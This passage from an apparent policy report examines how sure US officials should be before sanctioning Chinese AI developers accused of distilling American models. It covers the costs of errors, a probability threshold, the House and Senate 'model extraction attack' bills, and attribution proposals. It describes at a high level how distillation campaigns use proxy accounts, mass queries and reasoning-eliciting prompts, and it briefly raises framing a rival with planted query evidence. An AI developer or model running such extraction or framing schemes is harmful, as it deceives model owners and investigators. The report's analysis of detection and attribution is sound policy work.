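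Claims about future risk were easiest to defend when they rested on something other than distrust of the company. Kaspersky's software had deep access to federal computers, and the company was subject to Russian law whatever its managers intended. In Anthropic's case, all suppliers of similar models posed the same technical risk. Lin thought distrust could not make up for the lack of a technical risk specific to Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit majority was satisfied with the Pentagon's fear of what the company might do.

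An AI developer accused of distillation would face a different problem, because the facts themselves would be in dispute. A well-written file could avoid every fault that defeated the Xiaomi listing and still wrongly blame the developer for the activity of a reseller's accounts. The Hesai ruling offers the best chance of catching such a mistake, since a company that sees the unclassified evidence while officials are still deciding on the listing can point to the reseller.

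## What does it cost to act on weak evidence, or to wait for strong evidence?

Even a company that wins in court can lose a lot before the judgment. Xiaomi's shares fell about 10% the day after the Pentagon listed it in January 2021, cutting its market value by roughly $10 billion. A judge suspended the restrictions eight weeks later, but nobody compensated the shareholders who had sold in the meantime. The fall is only a rough measure of the damage because it also reflects investors' fears about what might come next.

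The cost can also be small. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from buying shares in SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, on the day it was due to price its initial public offering. The Treasury accused SenseTime of developing software that could identify Uyghur faces, which the company denied. SenseTime postponed the offering, found other investors and raised about $740 million before the end of the month, almost as much as it had planned.

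### Who else pays for a wrong restriction

Businesses often cut ties that the law would let them keep. The 2017 order against Kaspersky covered only federal agencies, but the American electronics chain Best Buy had stopped selling the company's software a few days earlier. Kaspersky's North American sales fell 8% that year, while its worldwide revenue grew. Some customers may have left because of newspaper reports about Russian hackers, and might have done so without the order.

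Banks have the strongest reason to be cautious. OFAC can fine an American company for dealing with a blocked party even if the company did not know the party was blocked. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for deliberately moving money for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Few customers earn a bank enough to justify even a small risk of a penalty that large.

This caution can hurt people with no connection to the target. The credit agency TransUnion flagged 8,185 Americans as possible matches with OFAC's list because it compared only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell to one of them, Sergio Ramirez, who sued on behalf of the group. A jury awarded them about $60 million, which higher courts later reduced.

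Over-compliance has also damaged American interests. BIS put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The IEEE, a large engineers' association, then stopped Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within a week, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. American companies held back from technical standards meetings that Huawei attended, and in June 2020 BIS had to issue a rule to make clear that they could take part.

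Open-weight models have many users who never deal with the developer, and a mistaken listing could affect them too. The closest precedent is Tornado Cash. When OFAC listed it in August 2022, GitHub, the main host for open-source code, removed the project's code and suspended the accounts of people who had worked on it. Five weeks later OFAC explained that Americans could lawfully copy, discuss and teach the code, and GitHub restored it in read-only form.

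If OFAC blocked Moonshot, the sites that host Kimi's weights would probably react just as fast. Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, would have to stop paying for its licence and find out whether it could keep using the model. Startups without lawyers would probably switch to another model to be safe. A criminal who had already downloaded Kimi would keep using it.

### Retaliation

On 22 June 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list, China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American companies. They included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to rebuild an American supply of the metals used in powerful magnets. According to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson said the ban followed the Pentagon's additions.

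China would probably have retaliated whether or not the Pentagon was right about Alibaba and Baidu. Better evidence reduces the risk of harming an innocent company but does little to reduce the risk of a trade dispute.

The United States and China now also use their lists in trade negotiations. In April 2025 China banned dual-use exports to 16 American organisations and barred 11 from trade with China and new investment there. On 9 November 2026 it extended its suspension of both measures by two months, citing the latest round of trade talks (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026)). The same day, BIS extended the suspension of its own rule on listed companies' affiliates for about the same period. When governments bargain with restrictions in this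 way, lifting or keeping one is weak evidence of whether the target was guilty.

### Credibility and false accusations

A false accusation makes later accusations harder to believe, including true ones. In August 2013 the British government asked Parliament to support military action in principle after a sarin attack near Damascus. British intelligence had judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible, and UN inspectors later confirmed the use of sarin. MPs rejected the motion by 285 votes to 272. They had several reasons, but the prime minister, David Cameron, said that the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons ten years earlier had poisoned public opinion.

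The loss of credibility can be expressed as a drop in a likelihood ratio. Suppose people normally think a government is nine times as likely to accuse a guilty company as an innocent one. Someone who thought a company was 20% likely to be guilty would raise that to 69% on hearing the accusation. If a well-known blunder had cut the ratio to three, the same person would reach only 43%.

Acting on weak evidence also encourages people to plant it. Hackers have planted evidence to blame other groups, as in the Olympic Destroyer attack, and an AI company might gain much more than they did by getting a competitor blacklisted. It could buy access to another company's model through a proxy service and leave details that pointed to the competitor. Nobody has documented an AI developer being framed this way.

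A 2010 experiment by Kaspersky suggests how far planted evidence might spread. The company suspected that other antivirus firms were copying its verdicts, so it labelled ten harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal, a service through which security firms share their findings. Within about ten days, up to 14 companies were flagging the files as malicious. An official who treated each company's verdict as independent confirmation would have been misled by Kaspersky's false labels.

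A rival can also do damage by giving officials a selective account, even if it forges nothing. YMTC alleges that something like this happened before BIS listed it. Officials still cannot ignore rivals, because a company whose model was copied usually has the best records of the copying.

### What waiting costs

Delay does the most damage where the harm is hard to undo. A smuggled chip, for example, can train models for years. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At the median rate, each month of delay adds about 12,000 chips, almost six times as many as DeepSeek said it used to train V3. At the lowest rate it adds about 800. Listing a company would stop only the chips that pass through it, and only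 until the smugglers found another route.

Waiting to put a company on the Entity List for distillation does less harm, because the victim can act on its own. A month's delay in stopping Moonshot's campaign could matter at the pace Anthropic reported, but Anthropic can close a suspicious account without proving who is behind it. A listing would not stop a proxy service from selling access to Claude.

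Evidence also disappears over time. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of American officials, including the Commerce Secretary. Microsoft suspected they had taken the key about two years earlier but could not confirm how, because it no longer had the logs. An AI company that deletes old records would have the same problem. But investigators can ask a company to preserve its logs long before anyone decides on a restriction.

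Witnesses may also leave a company during an investigation. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the chief executive whom American agents interviewed at Megaspeed in June 2025 left the company that August. Singapore's police later found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. Singapore also barred her from returning. Singapore's investigation of the company and six other people continues. Singapore says it asked the United States for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

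Targets can also reorganise before or after a listing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sugon, a Chinese maker of supercomputers, to its Entity List in June 2019. Within months, former Sugon managers had set up a new company, Nettrix, which went on to sell servers containing American chips. BIS did not list Nettrix until March 2025, more than five years later. The suspended rule on affiliates covers companies at least half owned by listed parties, so it would not necessarily cover a firm owned by former managers.

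Some delays have nothing to do with evidence against anyone. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would scrap the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled chip exports country by country. BIS took eighteen months, until November 2026, to publish a replacement, although it did not have to attribute anything to a particular buyer. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is higher, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

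### The postponed DeepSeek listing

In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the End-User Review Committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025. The Commerce Department had not published the decisions because the administration was trying to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay.

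By then BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Other sources told Reuters that Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions.

The committee's approval means its members thought the "reasonable cause" test was met, but the evidence against DeepSeek could still have been weak. The backlog also included cases where the evidence may have been much better. Several companies were due for listing because they had supplied Russian drones that Poland recovered in September 2025. Investigators can take a crashed drone apart and trace its components, which is usually easier than working out who was behind an account. Those listings stalled too, so better evidence against DeepSeek might not have made a difference.

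Stan describes the episode as officials reaching a conclusion that politicians declined to approve. That is a fair summary, although foreign policy is one of the legal purposes of export controls, so the government may consider it. But outsiders cannot tell whether a listing stalled because of weak evidence or because of a summit.

The delay left exporters worse informed. One source pointed out that American suppliers may not know what an obscure Chinese company does until the government lists it. The delay also hurt DeepSeek and CXMT. News reports identified them as firms that a government committee had judged to be security risks, but they could not ask the committee to remove them from the list because they had not been added to it.

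Beijing objected to the policy anyway. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Hu Qimu, a professor the newspaper interviewed, said the delay would be a positive signal if the report was true.

Political influence is harder to establish in the Megaspeed case. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that Nvidia's lawyer had contacted the investigators. According to the account Public Trust Tracker summarises, which comes largely from unnamed officials, BIS staff declined to meet the lawyer, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce paused its work later, at the Justice Department's request, so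 the order of events alone does not show that the lawyer got the inquiry stopped. When reporters asked about the Commerce Secretary's role, President Trump replied that he "might have delayed it".

When BIS finally acted against Megaspeed in November 2026, none of the seven companies it listed was in China.

### A threshold for acting

A government can use these costs to set a rule for how sure it should be before it acts. Let p be the probability that the company is guilty, C_wrong the cost of restricting an innocent company, and C_missed the cost of leaving a guilty one alone. Assume for now that restricting a guilty company prevents all the harm and costs nothing.

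If the government acts, it makes a mistake only if the company is innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. If it does nothing, it makes a mistake only if the company is guilty, so the expected cost is p × C_missed. Acting is better when

p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_wrong

Moving everything that contains p to the left gives p × (C_missed + C_wrong) > C_wrong, and therefore

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_missed)

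Only the ratio between the two harms matters, so neither needs a dollar value. If wrongly freezing a company's assets does three times as much harm as failing to freeze a guilty company's assets, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. If a measure is easy to reverse, so that using it wrongly does half as much harm as missing a guilty company, the threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 33%.

Here is how the two measures compare for a company that is 60% likely to be guilty, taking the cost of a missed case as 1:

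| Measure | Cost if the company is innocent | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset freeze | 3 | 75% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Reversible measure | 0.5 | 33% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The same evidence justifies the reversible measure but not the freeze. The law might still allow the freeze, since "reason to believe" is a lower standard than the one needed to justify it.

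### Where the rule runs into trouble

Nobody knows how much harm a wrong or missed listing does. An official who thinks that a stronger Chinese AI industry could decide a war will set C_missed very high and accept a low threshold. Hu argues that American restrictions have done little to slow China and have pushed its companies to develop their own technology, in which case a missed listing would do little harm or even some good. Huawei's experience partly supports both views. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, after American rules cut off its supply of advanced chips, but had nearly recovered by 2024, helped by phones with chips made in China. An official who thinks a wrong listing is as harmful as a missed one will act at 50%, and one who thinks it is three times as harmful will wait for 75%, even if they agree about all the evidence.

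A wrongly listed Chinese company bears most of the harm from the mistake and has no vote in American elections, while an official who fails to stop a smuggler may have to explain that to Congress. If the official counts only a tenth of the harm from freezing an innocent company's assets, C_wrong falls from 3 to 0.3, and the threshold for acting falls from 75% to 23%.

A restriction may prevent only part of the harm, and a less effective measure needs stronger evidence, even though it looks milder. If the reversible measure would stop only a quarter of a guilty company's smuggling, because the rest would move to other routes, the benefit of acting falls from 1 to 0.25. The threshold then rises from 33% to 0.5/0.75, or 67%.

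Retaliation changes the formula because it can follow whether or not the company is guilty. If it adds a cost R either way, the threshold becomes (C_wrong + R) / (C_wrong + C_missed). For the reversible measure, an R of 0.4 gives 0.9/1.5, or 60%. Once R is larger than C_missed, the threshold exceeds 100%, and no amount of evidence would justify acting. The administration may have reasoned roughly this way about DeepSeek. If so, it judged the risk to the trade truce to be greater than any harm DeepSeek could do with American technology, a judgement Congress and the public might want to dispute.

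The simple rule also ignores that a government can usually investigate further before deciding. Suppose that three more months of work would settle the question for certain, and that a tenth of the harm from a guilty company would happen in those months. If the company is 60% likely to be guilty, the expected loss from waiting is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06, compared with 1.2 for an immediate freeze. Investigations often fail, though. For the reversible measure, waiting would be worthwhile only if the investigation had more than about a 30% chance of settling the matter. Otherwise it would be better to impose the measure and keep investigating.

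Finally, the rule takes the probability of guilt as given, but companies respond to how governments decide. If a rival knows that a government will act at 33%, it only needs to plant enough evidence to reach that threshold.

A low threshold for evidence can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a government that required strong evidence would restrict 40% of developers that distil a rival's model and 2% of those that do not. Distilling would then raise a developer's risk of restriction by 38 percentage points. If the government accepted weaker evidence, it might restrict 55% of the guilty and 30% of the innocent. It would catch more of the guilty, but distilling would add only 25 points to the risk. A Chinese developer that expected to be sanctioned whatever it did would have little reason to avoid distilling its rivals' models.

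## What standards of evidence have been proposed?

Two bills before Congress would make distilling an American model without permission a ground for sanctions. Officials would no longer have to argue that a model's answers are trade secrets, or that copying them threatens the economy. But neither bill sets a standard of proof, so officials would decide for themselves how sure they must be that they have identified the right company.

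The House bill is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to IAPS. The Senate bill is the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (S. 5252), or BLADE Act, sponsored by two Republicans and two Democrats.

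Both bills use the term "model extraction attack" and define it in nearly the same words. A foreign person commits one by extracting the abilities of a closed American model in order to build or improve another model, if at least one of these is also true:

* The person got around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
* The person used fraudulent or unauthorised credentials.
* The person broke terms of use that specifically forbid using the model's answers to develop another model.

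The government would have 180 days to determine who had carried out such attacks and who had knowingly sold accounts for them. It would then publish the attackers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The bills differ mainly in what happens to the companies it identifies:

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | The End-User Review Committee votes, and a majority is enough | BIS must add every company identified |
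| Attacks that lead to the Entity List | Those after the government's initial assessment | Earlier ones too |
| Blocking | The President may impose it | The President must impose it |
| Waiver | Not needed | The President can waive either measure after explaining to Congress why that is in the national interest |
| Standard of proof | None | None |
| Notice to the company beforehand | None | None |
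| Appeal | None | None |

In June Huizenga offered a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), apparently for the annual defence bill. It keeps the committee's April change, which gave the work to the Commerce Department instead of the State Department, but adds no standard of proof, notice or appeal.

A listed company could still petition OFAC or the End-User Review Committee under existing procedures. The Senate bill might make it even harder to get off the Entity List, because a committee that has to list every identified company may not be free to remove one until Commerce withdraws its finding. Neither bill explains how a company gets off the Attackers List. A company might be able to sue over that list, as Hesai and DJI sued over the Pentagon's list, because the bar on court review covers only decisions under the 2018 export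 control act.

Commerce could not publish confidential information from a model's owner without the owner's permission. The owner, as the accuser, would therefore control much of what the public learned about the evidence, and neither bill would require Commerce to show the evidence to the accused.

Neither bill requires proof that the developer trained a model on the answers, or that the training helped. Collecting the answers for that purpose is enough. This removes the need to prove the claims that are hardest for outsiders to establish. The standard can be defended by comparison with burglary, which is a crime even if the burglar never sells what he stole. But it also means that the government could freeze a company's assets over copying that had no effect.

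The definition has no minimum size either, despite "Large-scale" in the Senate bill's title. It would cover a doctoral student in Munich who trained a small model on a few thousand of an American model's answers, against its terms of use. Commerce would probably not pursue the student, but if it did, the Senate bill would require the President to freeze the student's American property or justify a waiver to Congress. But a developer that buys transcripts from a reseller, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, might fall outside the definition because somebody else did the extracting.

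### Inferring what the queries were for

Both bills let officials infer the purpose of the queries from "the totality of circumstances". The Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), a case about whether an anonymous letter could justify a search warrant. The phrase means weighing all the evidence together instead of requiring each piece to pass a test of its own. In *Gates* the judge still had to find probable cause, but the bills adopt this way of weighing evidence without that threshold.

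They list four factors that officials may consider. One way to test these factors is to apply them to a hypothetical Chinese software firm whose 400 programmers use Claude through a proxy service because Anthropic does not sell it in China. The firm has bypassed a geographic limit, so only its purpose distinguishes it from an attacker. If each programmer sends 26 requests a day, the average in Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba's affiliates, the firm sends 468,000 requests in 45 days, three times the total Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

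| Factor in the bills | The software firm | A developer collecting training data |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of the queries | About 10,000 a day, in similar formats because one coding tool sends them | Thousands a day or more, in similar formats because a script sends them |
| Concentration on particular abilities | Nearly all coding | Often coding, reasoning or the use of tools |
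| Coordinated use of several accounts | Hundreds of accounts from one proxy service | Hundreds or thousands of accounts, often from a proxy service |
| Correlation with the development of another model | Only by coincidence | Likely, since developers collect data before a release |

Only timing separates the two, and how well it does so depends on whose model officials look at. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. Suppose ten Chinese developers each do the same. The chance that one particular developer releases a model in the 30 days after a burst of queries is then about 1 in 6, or 17%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

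1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84%

The bills refer only to "another AI model". An official who searched every developer's releases would nearly always find a match, so a match would be almost no evidence of distillation. If the official had already singled out one developer for other reasons, a match would be about six times as likely for a real distiller as for the software firm.

The factors also overlap, because a proxy service's customers tend to share its accounts and its traffic patterns. Imagine a service with 1,000 large customers, ten of which are collecting training data for one suspected developer. An AI company sees 1,000 clusters of accounts without knowing who is behind them. Assume that the factors other than timing fit 90% of the collectors and 30% of the ordinary customers, and that all the collectors are active shortly before the developer's release:

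| Clusters that match | Collecting training data | Ordinary customers | Share collecting training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, concentration and coordinated accounts | 9 | 297 | 3% |
| The same, and the timing | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| The same, and prompts that ask for the reasoning behind answers already known | 7.2 | 0.5 | 94% |

The last row assumes that 80% of the collectors send such prompts but only 1% of ordinary customers do. These percentages are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The four factors together give an official a probability of 15%, and the content of the prompts accounts for most of the increase in the final figure. The bills do not mention content, although "structure" might cover some of it and officials may consider other circumstances. An official could also make a finding without looking at the prompts.

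Even in the last row, somebody would have to show who the customer was. The four factors help establish what the queries were for, but are little help in identifying who sent them. The timing factor works properly only if officials already suspect a particular developer.

### The case for the bills

Supporters argue that chip controls lose much of their value if a Chinese developer can copy what American companies spent billions on. Huizenga told a Michigan radio station that distillation was "the new frontier of Chinese economic coercion", according to WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*. The advocacy group FDD Action endorses the House bill in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) because it would make distillation attacks cost more than they yield, while leaving alone distillation that a model's owner has allowed.

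Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* makes a better argument from the standpoint of evidence. It says that existing listings rest on files the public never sees, whereas a regular report to Congress would apply one method to every case and produce findings about each developer. The article concedes that the public record does not yet show how much any particular Chinese developer depends on distillation. Both bills require an assessment of the economic and security consequences of successful attacks, which nobody could do properly without asking how much the copying helped. They also require officials to examine the strengths and weaknesses of methods for detecting distillation. If Commerce did this honestly and published the results, Congress might learn what standard of proof is realistic.

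Just Security also prefers the House bill's discretionary sanctions. Discretion lets a President postpone sanctions or offer to drop them if a developer stops. The House bill gives past distillers an extra reason to stop, because the committee's vote covers only later attacks. Moonshot's campaign of May to July 2026 would not count towards the vote, but the President could still freeze the company's property over that campaign, and BIS could still use its existing powers.

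The argument for compulsory sanctions is that officials have rarely imposed sanctions when they had discretion. In 2025, the committee approved DeepSeek for the Entity List, but the administration held the listing back. Compulsory sanctions may not lead to action either, because officials can avoid making the finding that triggers them. The 2022 trade-secret act requires the President to name thieves every year and then sanction them, but for more than three years nobody named any.

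The missing standard of proof also matters more when sanctions are mandatory. Under the House bill, Commerce could publish a company's name on moderate evidence, and the President could wait for better evidence before freezing its assets. Under the Senate bill, a single finding would lead to the public list, the Entity List and the asset freeze. Officials would have to either wait for evidence strong enough to justify a freeze before naming a company, or freeze a company's assets on evidence that justified only naming it.

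The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the House bill would cost $35 million up to 2031, require five full-time employees for the extra work of sharing information and writing reports, and affect "very few additional people and entities". That may be a good forecast of how officials would behave, but the definition would allow them to apply the bill much more widely.

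### Objections and proposed changes

Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports the House bill but wants four changes. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that:

1. The definition relies too heavily on terms of service. These are private contracts, which differ between companies and change often. She would require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.
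2. The Attackers List would probably rest on what AI companies disclose instead of independently verified evidence. She wants a public summary of the evidence for each listing, even if the sources stay secret.
3. The bill lacks explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing.
4. The government has not explained how its own AI development fits the rules. The Pentagon wants models without usage limits, and commercial models refuse many military requests, so officials may be tempted to train around the refusals.

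Her narrower definition would protect the student in Munich but might not protect the software firm, whose proxy service may have used fraudulent accounts on its behalf. Much would still depend on whether officials judged the extraction to be systematic.

The public summary is the only one of the four changes that deals with proof. Its value would depend on what Congress required it to contain. The summaries OFAC gave the two Panamanian businessmen ran from two paragraphs to several pages. A one-sentence summary stating that a company made three million queries through 5,000 accounts would not help the company show that the accounts belonged to a reseller.

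A summary also helps most if the company sees it before the decision, but Maldonado does not propose advance notice. The government could object that notice would give a distiller time to close accounts and destroy records. This objection is stronger here than in Hesai's case, because Hesai's ties to the Chinese state were partly on the public record. However, Anthropic has already publicly accused several developers, which gave them enough warning to hide evidence.

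IAPS wants to go further in punishing distillers by having Congress treat any company identified under the House bill as having engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft. This would help the government use the sanctions in the 2022 act, because it would have less need to prove that the answers were secret or that the theft was significant. The House bill sets no standard of proof for identifying a company, but the identification would replace evidence that the 2022 act requires.

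Industry groups worry about the cost of compliance, which a Just Security article accepts as a legitimate concern. American cloud companies would have to screen customers for ties to listed developers, and a freeze would raise difficult questions for American firms with products built on Chinese open-weight models. The article proposes that the Treasury and Commerce issue licences and allow time to wind down dealings. These measures would reduce the harm from a mistaken listing but would not make one less likely.

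### What the government had adopted by December 2026

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, headed by Michael Kratsios, issued a memorandum known as NSTM-4 on 23 April, the day after the House committee's vote. Just Security quotes the memorandum's claim that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The memorandum promises that the government will tell American AI companies about the attackers and their tactics, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. IAPS notes that the memorandum recognises legitimate uses of distillation but does not say how the administration would punish anyone.

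The September advisory on six Chinese companies was consistent with the promise to share information. In *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, Kelley (2026) reports that the agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The government accused the companies by name five months after the memorandum, without having published a test for when to do so.

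In October two congressmen, one from each party, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which concentrates on defence. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. Pat Harrigan, the Republican sponsor, argues that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the cost.

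The bill contains no sanctions, but a common definition of a distillation campaign could improve the evidence for them. Each AI company now sets its own definition, so one company's figure of "24,000 accounts" may not be comparable with another's. Maldonado suggests that NIST and CAISI, the testing body that examined DeepSeek's models, also develop standards for detecting extraction and tracing it to its source. If those standards covered which logs to keep and for how long, an official or a judge would have records to check.

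Supporters hoped to attach the House bill to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, which often carries unrelated measures. In June FDD Action (2026) publicised a coalition letter that urged Congress to include AI export controls and cited distillation among the threats. Huizenga's text does not seem to have reached a House floor vote. The amendment credited to him in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* concerns missile technology for Australia and Britain.

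In July, senators planned to add three other chip measures to their version (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). At the start of December, it was still unclear whether the final version would include either distillation bill.

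According to the Congressional Record, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks also filed an amendment on collaboration against AI security threats. It draws on definitions in a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law. Just Security reports that uncertainty about competition law has limited what AI companies tell one another about distillation.

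More sharing between companies could improve attribution, because one company might hold a payment record that explains another's unidentified accounts. It could also lead two companies to report a single attribution as if it were two, for example if OpenAI relied on Anthropic's conclusion that a group of accounts belonged to Moonshot.

### Older proposals for checking accusations

Diplomats discussed standards for cyber accusations long before the dispute over distillation. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". It added that an operation's origin in a country's territory or networks may not be enough to blame its government. In 2021 a later UN group listed factors to consider, including the technical features of an incident, its scale and effects, the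 wider context, and the results of consultations between the states concerned.

The norms are voluntary, and the experts did not define "substantiated". American and British government lawyers have also insisted that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence. Like the distillation bills, the 2021 report gives officials a list of considerations but no threshold, although only the report's list includes talking to the accused. The norms cover accusations against states, so they would apply to a claim that Beijing directed Moonshot but not to a claim about Moonshot alone.

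In *Stateless Attribution* (2017), a study that Microsoft sponsored, the American research organisation RAND proposed an independent investigator called the Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Its members would be technical and policy experts from universities, research institutes and companies, with none from governments. Victims would ask it to investigate major incidents, and it would publish its findings and its confidence in them. Nobody has set up the consortium.

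In a distillation case, a body like this could examine the accuser's logs in confidence, test the suspect's open-weight model, and invite the suspect to reply. Its staff would not be competing with either company. But it would lack intercepted messages and informants, which may provide the best evidence of who was behind an account, and it could not compel a Chinese developer to hand over training records. Being independent of governments would not make it independent of industry, because many of the people qualified to do the work are employed by AI companies or hope to be.

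The closest working example is the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria. In 2018 members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gave its staff the power to identify those responsible. The investigators published their standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", and in April 2020 concluded that the evidence met it for three attacks by the Syrian air force. Syria and Russia rejected the findings. The standard is close to OFAC's, but the investigators explained their reasoning at length, including why they rejected the theory that the attacks were staged. Outsiders could therefore judge whether the evidence was stronger than the standard required.

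Eichensehr's proposal that governments publish enough evidence for others to check their accusations, which she made for cyberattacks by states, would not need a new institution. The test concerns how far others can check a claim, and it does not fix a probability. Applied to accusations that this report has already described, it gives fairly clear answers:

| Accusation | Could outsiders check it? |
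|---|---|
| North Korea stole $1.5 billion from Bybit | Largely, because the transfers were on a public ledger |
| DeepSeek's login page contained links to China Mobile | Yes, and two academics did |
| Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3 | No, because officials released no accounts, dates or tests |
| Moonshot harvested answers from Claude Opus | Only in part, because Anthropic published totals and examples but not the account details |

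The login page shows the test's main weakness. Outsiders could confirm the links, but the damaging claim was that DeepSeek gave data to the Chinese state. A government would have to release evidence for the claim that justifies the restriction, not just for the claim that is easiest to check.

Governments object that publishing evidence teaches attackers what to avoid. This objection is serious when the evidence comes from an informant, but weaker when it comes from fraudulent accounts that a company has already closed. Publishing those accounts might still expose ordinary customers of the same proxy service, so vetted outside experts might have to check the evidence instead. Eichensehr's standard is also stricter than Maldonado's public summary, which would describe the evidence without letting anyone test it.

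### Rules that need no culprit

A government can also avoid most of these problems by restricting a whole category of companies, as BIS did with its rule of 19 November 2026 on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

A week later, the Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the rule could delay Zhipu's next flagship model into 2027. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. No restriction aimed at either company alone has had a comparable effect.

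According to one of the sources, better safeguards against distillation had already helped to delay Zhipu's model. These safeguards also work without attribution, since an AI company can close suspicious accounts or hide its model's reasoning without knowing who the users are. The source may have had reasons to blame American companies for a late product, but the claim is plausible.

The drawback of a country-wide rule is low precision, where precision is the share of affected companies that did what the government wants to stop. If 300 Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad and six of them distil American models, a rule covering all 300 has a precision of 2%. If BIS instead put six suspects on the Entity List, each 60% likely to be guilty, the expected precision would be 60%, with about two innocent companies listed. The rule would affect 294 companies that did not distil anything,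 though most of them would suffer less than a company on the Entity List.

How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. If the government wants to slow Chinese AI as a whole, because the technology may reach the Chinese military whoever develops it, then covering the 294 companies is not a mistake, whether or not they are guilty. If it wants to punish or deter distillation, the rule is poorly designed, because a developer that stops distilling gets no more chips than one that continues. The rule may even encourage distillation, because a developer with less computing power has more reason to copy a rival's answers.

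Some measures that seem aimed at distillers would apply to every company in a country. IAPS wants to bar federal agencies from using AI models made by any "entity of concern", a term the House bill defines to include every company headquartered in China. The ban would therefore reach developers that have never queried an American model. It could be defended on the same grounds as the ban on Kaspersky's software, but not as a response to distillation.

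Rules for a category still require some attribution, because somebody has to find out who the customer is. The Business Times refers to a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix, a company, had operated Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre on Alibaba's behalf. A data centre that checked only the name on the contract would miss such an arrangement. Still, ownership and payment records are usually better evidence of who is renting a server than queries are of who is training a model.

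The rule also changes who has to produce the evidence. To put a developer on the Entity List, BIS has to find facts about a company whose records it cannot see. Under a licence requirement, the exporter has to apply and explain who will use the chips. BIS could offer licences where the Chinese customer let an auditor inspect its accounts and training records, so that an innocent developer could show it had not distilled anything. But Chinese law restricts what data companies may give foreign authorities, so the developer might have to refuse, and an official might wrongly treat the refusal as evidence of guilt.
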